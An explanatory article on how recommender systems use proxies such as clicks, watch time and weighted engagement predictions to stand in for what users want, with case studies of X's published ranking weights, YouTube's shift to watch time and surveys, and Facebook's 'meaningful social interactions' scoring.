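# Proxy variables in recommender systems, and how to test whether recommenders do what they claim

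## What does a recommender observe, and what is it trying to find out?

A recommender system selects and orders items for a particular person, such as posts in a social media feed, films on a streaming homepage, products in a shop or job adverts. Unlike a search engine, it can work without a query, which matters for news, for example, because people can't search for an event they haven't heard of. The first large online recommenders, at Amazon in the late 1990s and then at Netflix, used patterns such as "people who bought this also bought that". Recommenders now order most of what people see on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Spotify.

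*Are We Solving a Well-Defined Problem?* (Sun, 2025) takes the textbook definition of the recommendation task from a much-cited survey by Adomavicius and Tuzhilin. Given a set of users, a set of items, and a utility function r(u, i) that gives the usefulness of item i to user u, the recommender should find the item with the highest r for each user.

The difficult part is r, because no platform (the company or public body that runs a recommender) has a record of how useful each item is to each person. Its data amount to a huge table with a row for every user and a column for every item. Nearly all the cells are empty, and the filled ones record that a user clicked, bought, watched or rated an item. Designers therefore choose something in the record to stand in for usefulness. Every recommender needs such a proxy, a measurable variable used in place of something that nobody can measure directly.

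### What the platform records

Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, name three inputs to a recommendation: the content of the items, the attributes of the user, and the context, such as the time of day or the video now playing. User attributes include what people have told the platform about themselves and their history of activity on it. Attributes such as age, language and location help when a user has just joined, but the history soon outweighs them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos that average 20 seconds, and skips half of them. That person would generate more than half a million interaction records.

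People intend some of this behaviour as feedback to the platform, but not most of it. In *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*, Jannach, Lerche and Zanker reserve the term explicit feedback for a deliberate assessment by the user, such as a star rating, a thumbs-down or a ban on a track. Survey answers and instructions like "show me less of this" are also explicit feedback. Implicit feedback is behaviour that had some other purpose but from which a system can infer a preference, such as viewing a product page, finishing a song or sharing an article. The inference can be wrong. A long viewing time may mean that the reader was interested, had trouble understanding the text or stepped away, and a purchase may be a gift. Implicit signals also tend to be positive only. A log shows which tracks someone played, but not whether they disliked the others or never came across them.

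The line between explicit and implicit feedback is blurry. A five-star rating for a song is explicit feedback on the song, but also implicit feedback on the singer. Explicit feedback is also imperfect. Jannach and colleagues point out that many people rate a film for its quality rather than for how much they enjoyed it, and enjoyment is probably the better guide to what to recommend next. Ratings also take effort, so most items in a large shop have none. Sometimes the platform can't record the event that matters. Sun gives the example of job recommendation, where the platform can record a click on an advert but perhaps not the outcome of the application.

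Economists draw a related distinction between revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. Feedback is data that someone treats as evidence of a preference. Suppose a person watches an hour of celebrity gossip every night but asks for less of it in a survey. The implicit and explicit feedback conflict, and neither is automatically better evidence of what the person prefers. Stray and colleagues list cognitive biases, missing information, coercion and lowered expectations among the reasons behaviour can misrepresent what people prefer. Survey answers can also mislead, because respondents tend to give answers that others would approve of.

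Engagement is the industry's word for the behaviour that platforms count. Stray and colleagues define it as "user behaviors, generated in the normal course of interaction with the platform", that people believe to correlate with value to the user, the platform or other stakeholders. Clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time all qualify. Answers to pop-up surveys do not, because filling in surveys isn't part of ordinary use. A like is both engagement and explicit feedback, so the two categories overlap. The most important part of the definition is the belief about correlation, because people chose to count these behaviours as signs of value and may be wrong about a given user or kind of value.

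In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, the legal scholar Hildebrandt (2022) distinguishes two kinds of proxy in a recommender. A target proxy stands for the outcome that the system should achieve, as a click may stand for satisfaction. A feature proxy stands for a property of a user or an item, as a genre label stands for what a film is like. Her example is the question of how many people like long hair. To answer it from data, someone must decide which hair counts as long, including whether a dog's does, and which recorded act counts as liking. Long hair is easier to define than liking. She calls a click on a thumbs-up icon "a very remote proxy" for actually liking something, and adds that liking, needing and wanting are different things.

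The same variable can be both a feature and a target. For example, a model can use yesterday's click on a cycling video, which suggests an interest in cycling, to predict tomorrow's clicks.

### From catalogue to feed

Most large recommenders turn these data into a feed in broadly the same sequence of steps. First, moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. The remaining steps happen when a user opens the app.

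A catalogue may hold billions of items, too many to assess one by one while the user waits. So the system first uses fast, rough methods to pick out a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit the user. X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release and found that it gathers about 1,700 posts for the "For You" timeline, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. According to the documentation for X's newer code (X, 2026), the system finds the strangers' posts with two models. One condenses the user's characteristics and engagement history into a list of numbers, the other does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. The data used at this step are therefore the list of followed accounts,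 the user's history and a compressed description of each post.

The system then looks up more about each candidate, such as its text, its author and the length of any video, and passes this with the user's history to a machine-learning model. The model estimates how likely the user is to react in each of several ways. According to Narayanan, the underlying logic is to look at how similar users engaged with similar posts. X's 2025 code called for 15 such probabilities per post. The 2026 list includes likes, replies and reposts, as well as negative reactions such as blocking, muting and reporting. Other kinds of platform can use fewer predictions. *DRanker* (2026) describes a model for the Disney+ homepage that outputs an engagement score and an expected length of engagement for each title.

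Ranking requires a single number per item, and the model has produced several. A scoring formula combines them, usually as a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight the platform gives it. Blocks and reports have negative weights, so a higher predicted probability of either lowers a post's score. Some platforms add other signals, such as the credibility of the source. Research still uses this additive form. *SurvEval* (2026), a method for the later reordering step, calculates an item's value as a weighted sum of separate estimates for outcomes such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares.

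Much depends on the weights. For example, a user might like or reply to either of two posts, A and B, and a like has a weight of 1.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply is worth 10 | Score if a reply is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.20 + 0.025 = 0.225 |

Post A ranks first if a reply is worth 10 likes, and B ranks first if it is worth 5, even though the user and the model's four predictions are the same in both cases. For a reply weight of w, A's lead over B is 0.015w − 0.10, which is positive only if w is above about 6.7. The order therefore depends on how much the platform values a reply relative to a like, which can't be worked out from the predictions.

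In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) call predicting reactions "a forecasting task" and setting the weights "a judgment made by the platform". Platforms do revise the weights by margins as large as the one in the example. In August 2026, X published weights that cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0.

Scores of this kind usually rate each item separately, so if a user often engages with one author, that author's posts will all score well and crowd out everything else at the top of the feed. Many systems therefore make a final pass that compares the items with one another. X lowers the scores of repeated authors, and other platforms spread out topics or sources. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists diversity, fairness and monetisation as the usual aims of this stage. The data at this stage are the scores and facts about the whole list, such as how many posts share an author.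 Finally, the platform inserts advertisements and other modules. X's 2025 code has about twenty of these and puts them at fixed positions among the ranked posts.

### Three questions about the same feed

Asking whether a recommender works could mean asking any of three questions. Does the proxy represent the stated aim, which is what the platform publicly says its recommender does for users? Does the model predict the proxy accurately? Do the items on the screen follow from the predictions? The answer can be yes to any one of these questions and no to the other two.

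A platform may say that it aims to show people posts they will find worthwhile. Its target proxy is the whole score, including the weights, so a weight of 5 for a reply and a weight of 10 give two different measures of what is worthwhile. Choosing between them requires evidence from outside the formula, such as what users say about the posts afterwards. A better prediction model or more exact measurement is not enough. Stray and colleagues give the example of older users who read more slowly than younger ones. A platform that treats reading time as satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied the older users are, even if it measures reading time exactly.

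A predicted 0.10 chance of a like is accurate if users like about ten of every hundred items shown with that prediction. Researchers often test a recommender offline by hiding part of an old log, training the model on the rest and checking whether it ranks the hidden items highly. Sun describes two ways this test can overstate a model's performance. If the researchers split the log without regard to time, the model learns from events that happened after the recommendation. And where people buy the same things repeatedly, as with groceries, a model can score well by recommending what the customer always buys.

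Even if the test avoids both faults and the result is perfect, it shows only that the predictions match recorded behaviour. A model could predict every click correctly, and we still wouldn't know whether users were glad they had clicked.

High accuracy also does not guarantee that the feed reflects the predictions. Bekavac and Mayer traced how X's 2025 code handles a reply from someone the viewer does not follow. After the weighted sum, the code multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the original. If post A in the example were such a reply and B an ordinary post from a followed account, A's score would drop from 0.30 to about 0.17. B would then lead with 0.25, even with a reply worth 10. Filters can also remove a post regardless of its score.

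Some of these departures serve the user, and a feed with no spam filter or variety rule would probably be worse. But because of them, an accuracy figure for the model doesn't describe the feed. Reading the code only partly shows how the two differ, because both factors of 0.75 are defaults that X can override on its live service, and the release does not include the live values.

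## Why must a computer use stand-ins for what people want?

A program can rank posts by any quantity it can calculate, but it can't calculate what a person wants until someone defines that as a quantity. In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, Hildebrandt places the first proxy at the point where a designer turns a purpose into a computable task. Because liking, needing and wanting differ, the designer must choose one or a blend. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette, need to quit and no longer like the taste. The designer must then describe the chosen purpose in terms of recorded behaviour, such as the user's past clicks on similar items or purchases of the same item by similar users. If the designer relies on similar users, someone must also define "similar".

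### Deciding what counts

In Hildebrandt's example, liking was harder to define than long hair. She adds that rich concepts like this are often what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested, meaning that people disagree fundamentally about what they refer to. An engineer can pick one meaning for a project, which gives the system something to compute but leaves out the tacit understanding that lets a friend tell a delighted thumbs-up from a polite one. Labelling examples by hand still requires choosing a meaning, because the labellers follow somebody's instructions about what liking is.

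Hildebrandt's argument is very general, since it also applies to I-beams, fevers and exam results. A doctor has to decide what temperature counts as a fever, but thermometers are still useful. The argument establishes that a concept differs from its measurement, but not by how much in any particular recommender. It would hold whether a thumbs-up matched people's considered opinion of a video 95% of the time or only 55%.

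Clicks and purchases are real events, but they become proxies when someone uses them as evidence of something else. Hildebrandt argues that the data are not the event itself. If someone leaves a video running while looking for their keys, the log might still record a 40-second view. People designed the measurement that turned the event into that record, and calling the result "raw data" hides their decisions.

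Hildebrandt's larger criticism is that the industry has adopted the assumptions of behaviourism, the school of psychology going back to Pavlov, Watson and Skinner that studied observable responses. Most people would call saliva an imperfect sign of something real, appetite, whereas the view she criticises treats saliva as the real thing and "appetite" as a vague word for it. She thinks this confuses the modest claim that we have access only to what we can observe with the much bolder claim that nothing else exists or matters.

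The reversal makes it impossible to test whether a platform is right about what its users like, because liking then just means clicking. A platform that treats a click as a sign of liking can find out how often people click on things they dislike. It is unclear how many engineers believe that liking just means clicking. Hildebrandt infers that they do from how they design and evaluate recommenders, but she grants that people who work on targeting probably know that their data are only proxies. Her charge is more convincing as a description of what companies do with their metrics than of what their staff think.

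### The smart pantry and the submarine

Even if everyone agreed on what wanting means, a platform would still have to work out from behaviour whether a given person wants a given thing. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders food to match. In the example, the maker has no ulterior motive and makes money only if owners enjoy the pantry enough in the long run to buy another or recommend it to their friends.

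In many ways the pantry works well. The milk never runs out, and now and then the pantry orders a sample of an unfamiliar food that the owner turns out to like. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and until now has coped by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry's records show that the owner finishes every bag, so it orders large bags, and then more of them. It predicted correctly that the owner would eat the Doritos, but the owner ends up eating far more than they want to and would pay little or nothing to keep the machine.

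The paper calls inferring a mental state from behaviour that reflects it imperfectly an inversion problem. Natural scientists face similar problems, and the paper gives sonar as an example. A submarine commander can't see out and has only a list of how long sound waves took to come back. To turn a time into a distance, the commander needs to know how fast sound travels in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. At 1,500 metres per second, an echo that returns after four seconds comes from an object three kilometres away. A longer list of echo times might help the commander predict the next one, but it wouldn't supply the speed of sound.

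In the same way, more click data helps a platform predict clicks but doesn't show how wanting something leads people to click on it. It is easier to mistake clicks for what people want than to mistake sonar echo times for a ship, because the reason for a click seems obvious.

The comparison slightly overstates how precise psychology is. Physicists have an accurate model of sound in water, while the link between wanting and clicking varies with the person, their mood and the time of night. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept this, and say that most of the formal models needed for inversion don't exist yet.

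They also accept that the problem disappears if a platform's only goal is engagement, because the platform can record engagement directly. Its predictions may still be inaccurate and someone must still define engagement, but there is no hidden mental state to infer. Few companies can avoid the problem completely in this way. A streaming service that wants its customers to be subscribers in five years' time can't observe that today, so today's viewing becomes a proxy for loyalty. The pantry's maker has the same problem, since it depends on repeat sales and still gets the Doritos wrong. A platform that aims only at engagement also can't cite its engagement figures as proof that it gives people what they want.

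### Identical records, different users

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a mathematical model of what the records leave out. It describes a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side, and treats the reflective side's preferences as the user's own. After each video the user watches, there is a probability q that the reflective side wants to continue. Once it has had enough, it gets nothing more from the session. The user may still keep watching, because each video has a probability p of drawing the impulsive side on to the next one, whatever the reflective side wants. The paper calls p the content's "moreishness".

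Let v be the average value of a video that the reflective side wants, and W the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. An average session then contains 1/(1−q) wanted videos followed by p/(1−p) unwanted ones. As long as the user expects to benefit from visiting at all, this gives:

average session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

average net benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

Take two users, Ana and Ben, with v = 4 and W = 1 for both.

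| | q | p | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 15 − 1 = 14 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

Both watch six videos on average, but Ana gets seven times as much value from watching. Ben's p is Ana's q, and his q is her p. In this model, swapping the two leaves the probability of every possible session length unchanged, so a platform couldn't tell Ana and Ben apart by session length, however many sessions it recorded. If p were zero for everyone, the platform could reasonably take longer sessions as a sign of happier users, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, but it can't tell from session lengths whether p is zero.

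Real platforms record much more than session length, and the extra signals can help. Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing behaviour that tends to be automatic, such as clicking, with behaviour that tends to be deliberate, such as finishing an article or commenting on it. Where the two diverge, the clicks deserve less trust. But this comparison requires already knowing which behaviour is more deliberate, and that knowledge comes from psychology rather than from the log.

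Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered the extreme case of an observer who can predict everything a person will do. The observer tries to separate the person's goals from their "planner", the more or less rational process that turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour is compatible with any goals, given a suitable planner. For example, watching celebrity gossip every night is equally consistent with loving gossip and choosing well, hating it and choosing as badly as possible, or having no goals and acting by rote.

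Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do to break such ties, doesn't work here. The explanation that the person hates gossip and chooses badly is about as simple as the explanation that they love it and choose well, because it only reverses both parts. The explanation that they have no goals is simpler than any realistic explanation that combines good sense and bias.

The proof concerns only what follows from behaviour. In practice, people also bring other knowledge to the question, so nobody seriously believes that people spend their evenings working against their own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that we often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that we share assumptions about what people are like. They conclude that any system that infers preferences must have some such assumptions built in. For example, a platform that treats every click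 as a want assumes that people click on what they want.

### Why not just ask?

Platforms can ask people directly, and do so through star ratings and satisfaction surveys. But surveys cost more than counting clicks, so the answers cover few users and few items. With a good sample, a platform can apply the findings to people it didn't survey. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example, a survey might find that 50-year-old pantry owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mostly don't mind. The pantry's maker could then apply the finding to its other customers.

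Even with a larger budget for asking people, their answers would still be proxies. An answer is a recorded act that stands for how someone feels, and it can change with the question. *Evaluation Scale or Output Format* describes the classic demonstration, an experiment by the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic. One gamble offered a 28 in 36 chance of winning $10, and the other a 3 in 36 chance of winning $100. On average they pay about $7.78 and $8.33. Most people chose the likelier win, but when asked to price each gamble, most put the higher price on the $100 one. Both questions seem to be about which gamble is worth more, but they produced opposite answers. According to *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, later researchers produced similar reversals by changing how they framed the question or which other options they offered.

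One possible reason is that people construct some of their preferences at the moment of choice, rather than having a complete set beforehand. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* describes this as still debated. If people do this, then for some questions there is no earlier, fixed preference for a survey or a click to measure.

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, in *Human bias in algorithm design*, also reject replacing behaviour entirely with what people say. People often know that they prefer one food, such as nachos, without being able to explain why. But they also think that behaviour alone misleads. They report that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow ones that Netflix recommends. They call the watch-list choices "shoulds" and the streaming choices "wants".

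It isn't obvious which of the two a recommender should follow. Someone who saves a documentary on Sunday and watches a comedy after work on Tuesday may have decided sensibly both times. Kleinberg and Mullainathan define preferences as what people would choose "if they chose more deliberately and consciously", which favours the documentary, but they admit in the same note that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean". So the inversion problem doesn't eliminate Hildebrandt's, because someone has to decide which mental state to look for before anyone can try to infer it.

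### The economists' case for choice

Many economists would say we needn't worry about mental states, because choices are the best available evidence of preference. This revealed-preference approach began with Paul Samuelson in 1938, when economists widely thought that nobody could measure utility. The basic inference, as Laffont (2018) states it in *Revelation of Preferences*, is that a rational consumer who buys one basket of goods when another would have cost less must value the cheaper basket less.

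The theory that grew out of this is more rigorous than the slogan "people choose what they want". *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces its main steps. Samuelson set conditions on observable choices. For example, someone who buys A when they could have afforded B shouldn't buy B on another day when they could have afforded A. In 1950 Houthakker showed that, with further conditions, this approach has the same implications for demand as the older theory of utility. In 1967 Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Economists now use such functions to predict choices in situations they haven't observed, much as a recommender estimates the empty cells in its table of users and items.

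The economists Gul and Pesendorfer defended the approach combatively in their essay *The Case for Mindless Economics*. *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on*, a 2015 blog post, quotes their central argument. If a new theory based on psychological evidence predicts different choices, economists can test it against choices, and if it doesn't, it adds nothing. Applied to the pantry, the argument would imply that any regret worth caring about will eventually show up in behaviour, perhaps when the owner sells the machine.

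There is also a moral argument for relying on people's choices. An engineer who overrides them in favour of what people "really" want is claiming to know better than they do. Douglas Bernheim, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), accepts much of the evidence that people choose inconsistently but denies that this makes them poor judges of their own lives in general. He would set their judgement aside only where research shows that they misunderstood what their options would lead to. By that test, a click on a misleading headline is poor evidence of what the reader wants, because the reader expected a different article. The Doritos case is harder to judge because the owner knows what is in the bag.

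Gul and Pesendorfer's argument works if the goal is to forecast behaviour. Ana and Ben behave identically, so a theory that distinguishes them doesn't improve a forecast of session lengths. But the difference between them matters a great deal to Ben, and to anyone who wants to know whether the platform is good for him. A platform that says it serves its users is making a claim about whether they benefit, as well as about what they do.

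A choice also reveals a preference only if we know what the person thought they were choosing. In an example Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would make bad predictions about her next meal. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) replies that economists can allow for mental states when they describe the options and still treat preference itself as a matter of behaviour. On this approach, Sam chose what she took to be avocado cream. This may well save the theory, but it doesn't help a recommender much, because its log records which items people clicked on, not what they thought those items were.

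A choice also doesn't always depend on the merits of the options. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes someone who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks candidate A. An observer concludes that they prefer A, but they ignore the contents and always take the file on top. They could do this consistently every day. In a feed, the recommender chooses what goes on top and then treats the resulting clicks as evidence of preference. Laffont's inference also depends on prices and on knowing what else the buyer could have had, but a free feed has no prices and the user sees only a small part of the catalogue. At most, a click shows that someone preferred an item to whatever else was on the screen.

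A more radical version of the theory avoids these problems by defining preferences in economics as nothing more than patterns of choice, which leaves no gap between the two. Beck distinguishes this from the claim that choices are the only evidence economists should use. The radical version is close to the reversal that Hildebrandt objects to, except that its defenders state it openly and limit it to economics. But as Beck points out, it also makes preferences useless as explanations. If a preference for vegetarian food is just a pattern of choosing it, then "I chose the falafel because I prefer vegetarian food" means little more than that I choose such things. If a platform used "prefer" in this sense, "We show you what you prefer" would mean "we show you more of what you have clicked on", which is probably not what its users understand.

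### Better and worse proxies

Despite these objections, choices are still some evidence of what people want. Even Morewedge and colleagues, who call the industry's reliance on revealed preference "outmoded and indefensible", say that behaviour can identify preferences nobody knew about. The objections are to treating a click as the definition of a preference, or as conclusive proof of one.

Search engines show how a proxy can be improved. People tend to click on results near the top of the page, even when a lower one answers their question better, because they look from the top and stop early. Researchers measured this habit by tracking eye movements, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan report that their work led to ranking methods that account for a result's position when interpreting clicks. An adjusted click is still a proxy for a useful answer, but a more accurate one. The improvement required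 evidence from outside the click log, but not a complete theory of what searchers want. Kleinberg and Mullainathan recommend a similarly modest change to the pantry, which could keep ordering fruit and vegetables as before but treat the Doritos as uncertain.

Hildebrandt agrees that designers can choose better proxies, though never one identical to what it stands for. She is less hopeful about what refined metrics can do by themselves, partly because people change their behaviour when they are measured, and she thinks the companies' incentives would also have to change.

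Her distinction between liking, needing and wanting also implies that the better proxy depends on what the recommender is supposed to do for its users. Whether someone finished an article may be a better guide than a click to whether they enjoyed it, but no guide to whether they needed to read it.

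## What do platforms say their recommenders do, and what do they optimise?

Platforms usually state the purpose of a recommender in a sentence or two on a help page. In *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*, X says it aims to deliver "the best of what's happening in the world right now". On another help page, X adds that it looks for content that is "relevant, credible, and safe". Meta says it wants people on Facebook to see the content "most valuable to them". Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president at YouTube, wrote in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that the system helps people "find the videos they want to watch and that will give them value". TikTok promised "content and creators you love" in its 2020 explanation of the For You feed, and Netflix promises "a show or movie to enjoy with minimal effort" on its help page.

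A computer can't calculate any of these aims directly, so each company has also chosen behaviour to predict as a proxy. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* says the company wants people to see content they "enjoy and find interesting". Two sentences later, it says Meta's models help to select the content "you're most likely to engage with".

| Platform | Stated aim | Known predictions | Published weights | Main things undisclosed |
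|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | The best of what's happening | Likes, replies, shares, viewing time, blocks, reports and others | Yes, in 2023 and since August 2026 | Training data, some live settings |
| YouTube | Videos people want and that give them value | Clicks, watch time, likes, survey ratings | None | How much each prediction counts |
| Facebook and Instagram | Valuable or enjoyable content | Many kinds of engagement | None, but the press has reported old Facebook weights | Current weights |
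| TikTok | Content and creators people love | Likes, comments, plays, playing time | None, but the press has reported a formula without its values | The values in the formula |
| Netflix | Something to enjoy with little effort | Likelihood of watching, later signs of satisfaction | None | How it scores satisfaction |

EU law requires platforms to describe their main ranking parameters in plain language, but they can do this without giving any numbers. X is the only one of these companies that publishes its current weights.

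### X's weights, 2023 to 2026

Twitter (now X) first released its code on 31 March 2023. The release left out many parameters, but a readme file in a companion repository gave a weight for each predicted reaction. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, spotted the file, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. A predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 150 times as much as a like.

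The next major release, in September 2025, revealed less about what X rewarded. The code showed which reactions X predicted, but not how it weighted them. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 weights in the code, all with a default value of 0.0. Those can't be the live values, because every post would then score zero.

X published a rewritten system in a new repository on 20 January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes a promise by X's owner, Elon Musk, to repeat the release every four weeks. The new system relies on a model derived from Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. In the notes to the May 2026 version, X wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and most of its rules of thumb, so that the model learns what is relevant from each user's engagement history. The notes gave the scoring formula but not the weights, which X published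 in August.

The table compares the main 2023 weights with those from August 2026, as listed in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing firm's guide to the code.

| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | Not listed | 20 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | Not listed |
| Following the author | Not listed | 4 |
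| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each second of viewing | Not listed | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" | −74, shared with mute and block | −43.2 |
| Mute | −74, as above | −58.8 |
| Block | −74, as above | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

X's new weights don't show by themselves how much each reaction affects a post's score, because they are multiplied by predicted probabilities, and some reactions are far rarer than others. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of liking a post, a 0.1% chance of copying its link and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. With weights of 0.5, 20 and −234, the like adds 0.025 to the score, the copied link adds 0.020 and the report subtracts 0.023, so the three effects are about the same size. The fact that a copied link is worth 40 likes therefore isn't enough to conclude, as Social Media Today did, that X is mainly trying to drive shares.

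X's engineers seem to have intended something like this. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August code, mentions a comment saying that the weights also allow for how common each action is. To work out how much X values an action, an outsider would therefore need to know how often each action occurs as well as the published weights.

The same blogger counted about sixty predictions per post, four times as many as the May notes listed. Some weights also depend on who wrote the post. If the user and the author follow each other, a predicted reply to an original post counts for 20 instead of 5. This favours friends' posts that the user will probably answer, but does little for those the user would enjoy reading but not answer.

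The weights have continued to change. Mick, a user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, reports in his thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December 2026 the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had risen from 43.2 to 55.72, which he describes as a higher cost. Relative to likes, however, the penalty had fallen, from about 86 likes in August to about 79 in December, because the weight of a like had also risen, to 0.708.

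Mick also found that X now labels posts that fish for replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies to these posts don't count in the ranking. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was live, because one switch is missing from the public code. But the rule's existence suggests that X doesn't regard every reply as a sign of a good post.

The missing switch is typical of what remains hidden. In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where running code depended on something X had left out, including the ranking models and the instructions Grok uses to label posts "spam" or "low quality". X's newer repository includes a small trained model that outsiders can run, but a model's behaviour depends heavily on its training data. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that two algorithms trained on the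 same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. The experts quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* also thought the release was not very meaningful, because the data behind the model are unclear.

Based on the published evidence, X's proxy for "the best of what's happening" is a combination of predicted reactions. In the August list, the four reactions with the highest weights are copying a post's link, replying to it, quoting it and sending it in a direct message, which are all ways of passing a post on or answering it. The list has no positive weight for credibility, although X filters out posts it considers spam or abuse.

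### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time and surveys

YouTube has changed its main proxy twice. In its early years it ranked videos largely by clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time, the minutes people spend on a video. Goodrow recalls that views immediately fell by 20%, and that the company accepted the loss because it thought viewers were getting more value.

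YouTube also set its staff a target for the new metric, watch time. John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018), which includes a chapter by Goodrow, describes a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. That was about ten times the daily viewing when YouTube adopted the goal, and the company reached it in October 2016.

In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin explained how YouTube ranked videos. Their model estimated the watch time that YouTube could expect each time it showed someone a video. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. A hundred people click on the first and watch for a minute on average, while 40 click on the second and watch for five minutes on average. The second video gets fewer clicks but averages 12 seconds of watch time per showing, compared with 6 seconds for the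 first.

| | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Average minutes per click | Expected minutes per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First video | 100 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Second video | 40 | 5 | 0.20 |

Ranking by clicks puts the first video on top, while ranking by watch time puts the second on top. To estimate watch time per showing, the engineers trained a model to tell clicked videos from unclicked ones, weighting each click by the time watched. For each video, the model learns the ratio of total minutes watched to showings without a click, which is 100/900, or 0.11, for the first video and 200/960, or 0.21, for the second. Both are close to the true minutes per showing because most showings don't lead to a click.

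Ranking by watch time penalises misleading thumbnails, but it can't distinguish an hour that someone enjoyed from an hour they regretted. YouTube therefore began surveying viewers. According to Goodrow, it asks them to rate videos they have watched from one to five stars, and counts only videos with four or five stars towards what the company calls "valued watchtime". Few people fill in the surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict how everyone else would answer. YouTube holds back some of the real answers to check the predictions.

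Surveys supplemented the older proxies. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), by Zhao and colleagues at Google, describes a ranking model that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and time watched, and signs of satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. A formula multiplies the predictions together, with weights that engineers adjust by hand. YouTube has never published those weights, so outsiders can't tell whether a rise in predicted satisfaction outweighs, for example, two extra minutes of viewing. The later discussion of better proxies covers whether training on surveys improves recommendations.

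### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find "relevant content" to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

To put the new goal into practice, the company gave each type of interaction points for how meaningful it considered them, according to internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen copied and the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in September 2021. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. These points were also multiplied according to how closely the two people were connected.

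These weights reflect a theory of what is meaningful. Some of it is sensible, because writing a paragraph to a friend takes more thought than tapping a button. But the system could count comments without distinguishing support from insults, so a post that started a quarrel could earn as many points as one that started a good conversation. Facebook staff raised this problem, and the company revised the weights. According to the *Washington Post*, reporting on the same documents in October 2021, the angry emoji was initially worth five times as much as a like and was worth nothing by September 2020.

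Zuckerberg publicly justified the change by research on well-being, but staff memos described a worrying fall in comments and original posts during 2017. The company may well have had both reasons, since a feed full of conversation could be better for users and also give them more reason to return.

Facebook no longer uses the 2018 formula, and its feed would now be hard to describe as built around interactions between friends. In 2021 it began to give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. From 2022 it put more effort into recommending videos and posts from strangers, as TikTok does. In April 2025, Meta defended itself in a US antitrust trial with figures showing that posts by friends took up 17% of the time people spent on Facebook, down from 22% two years earlier, and 7% on Instagram, down from 11%.

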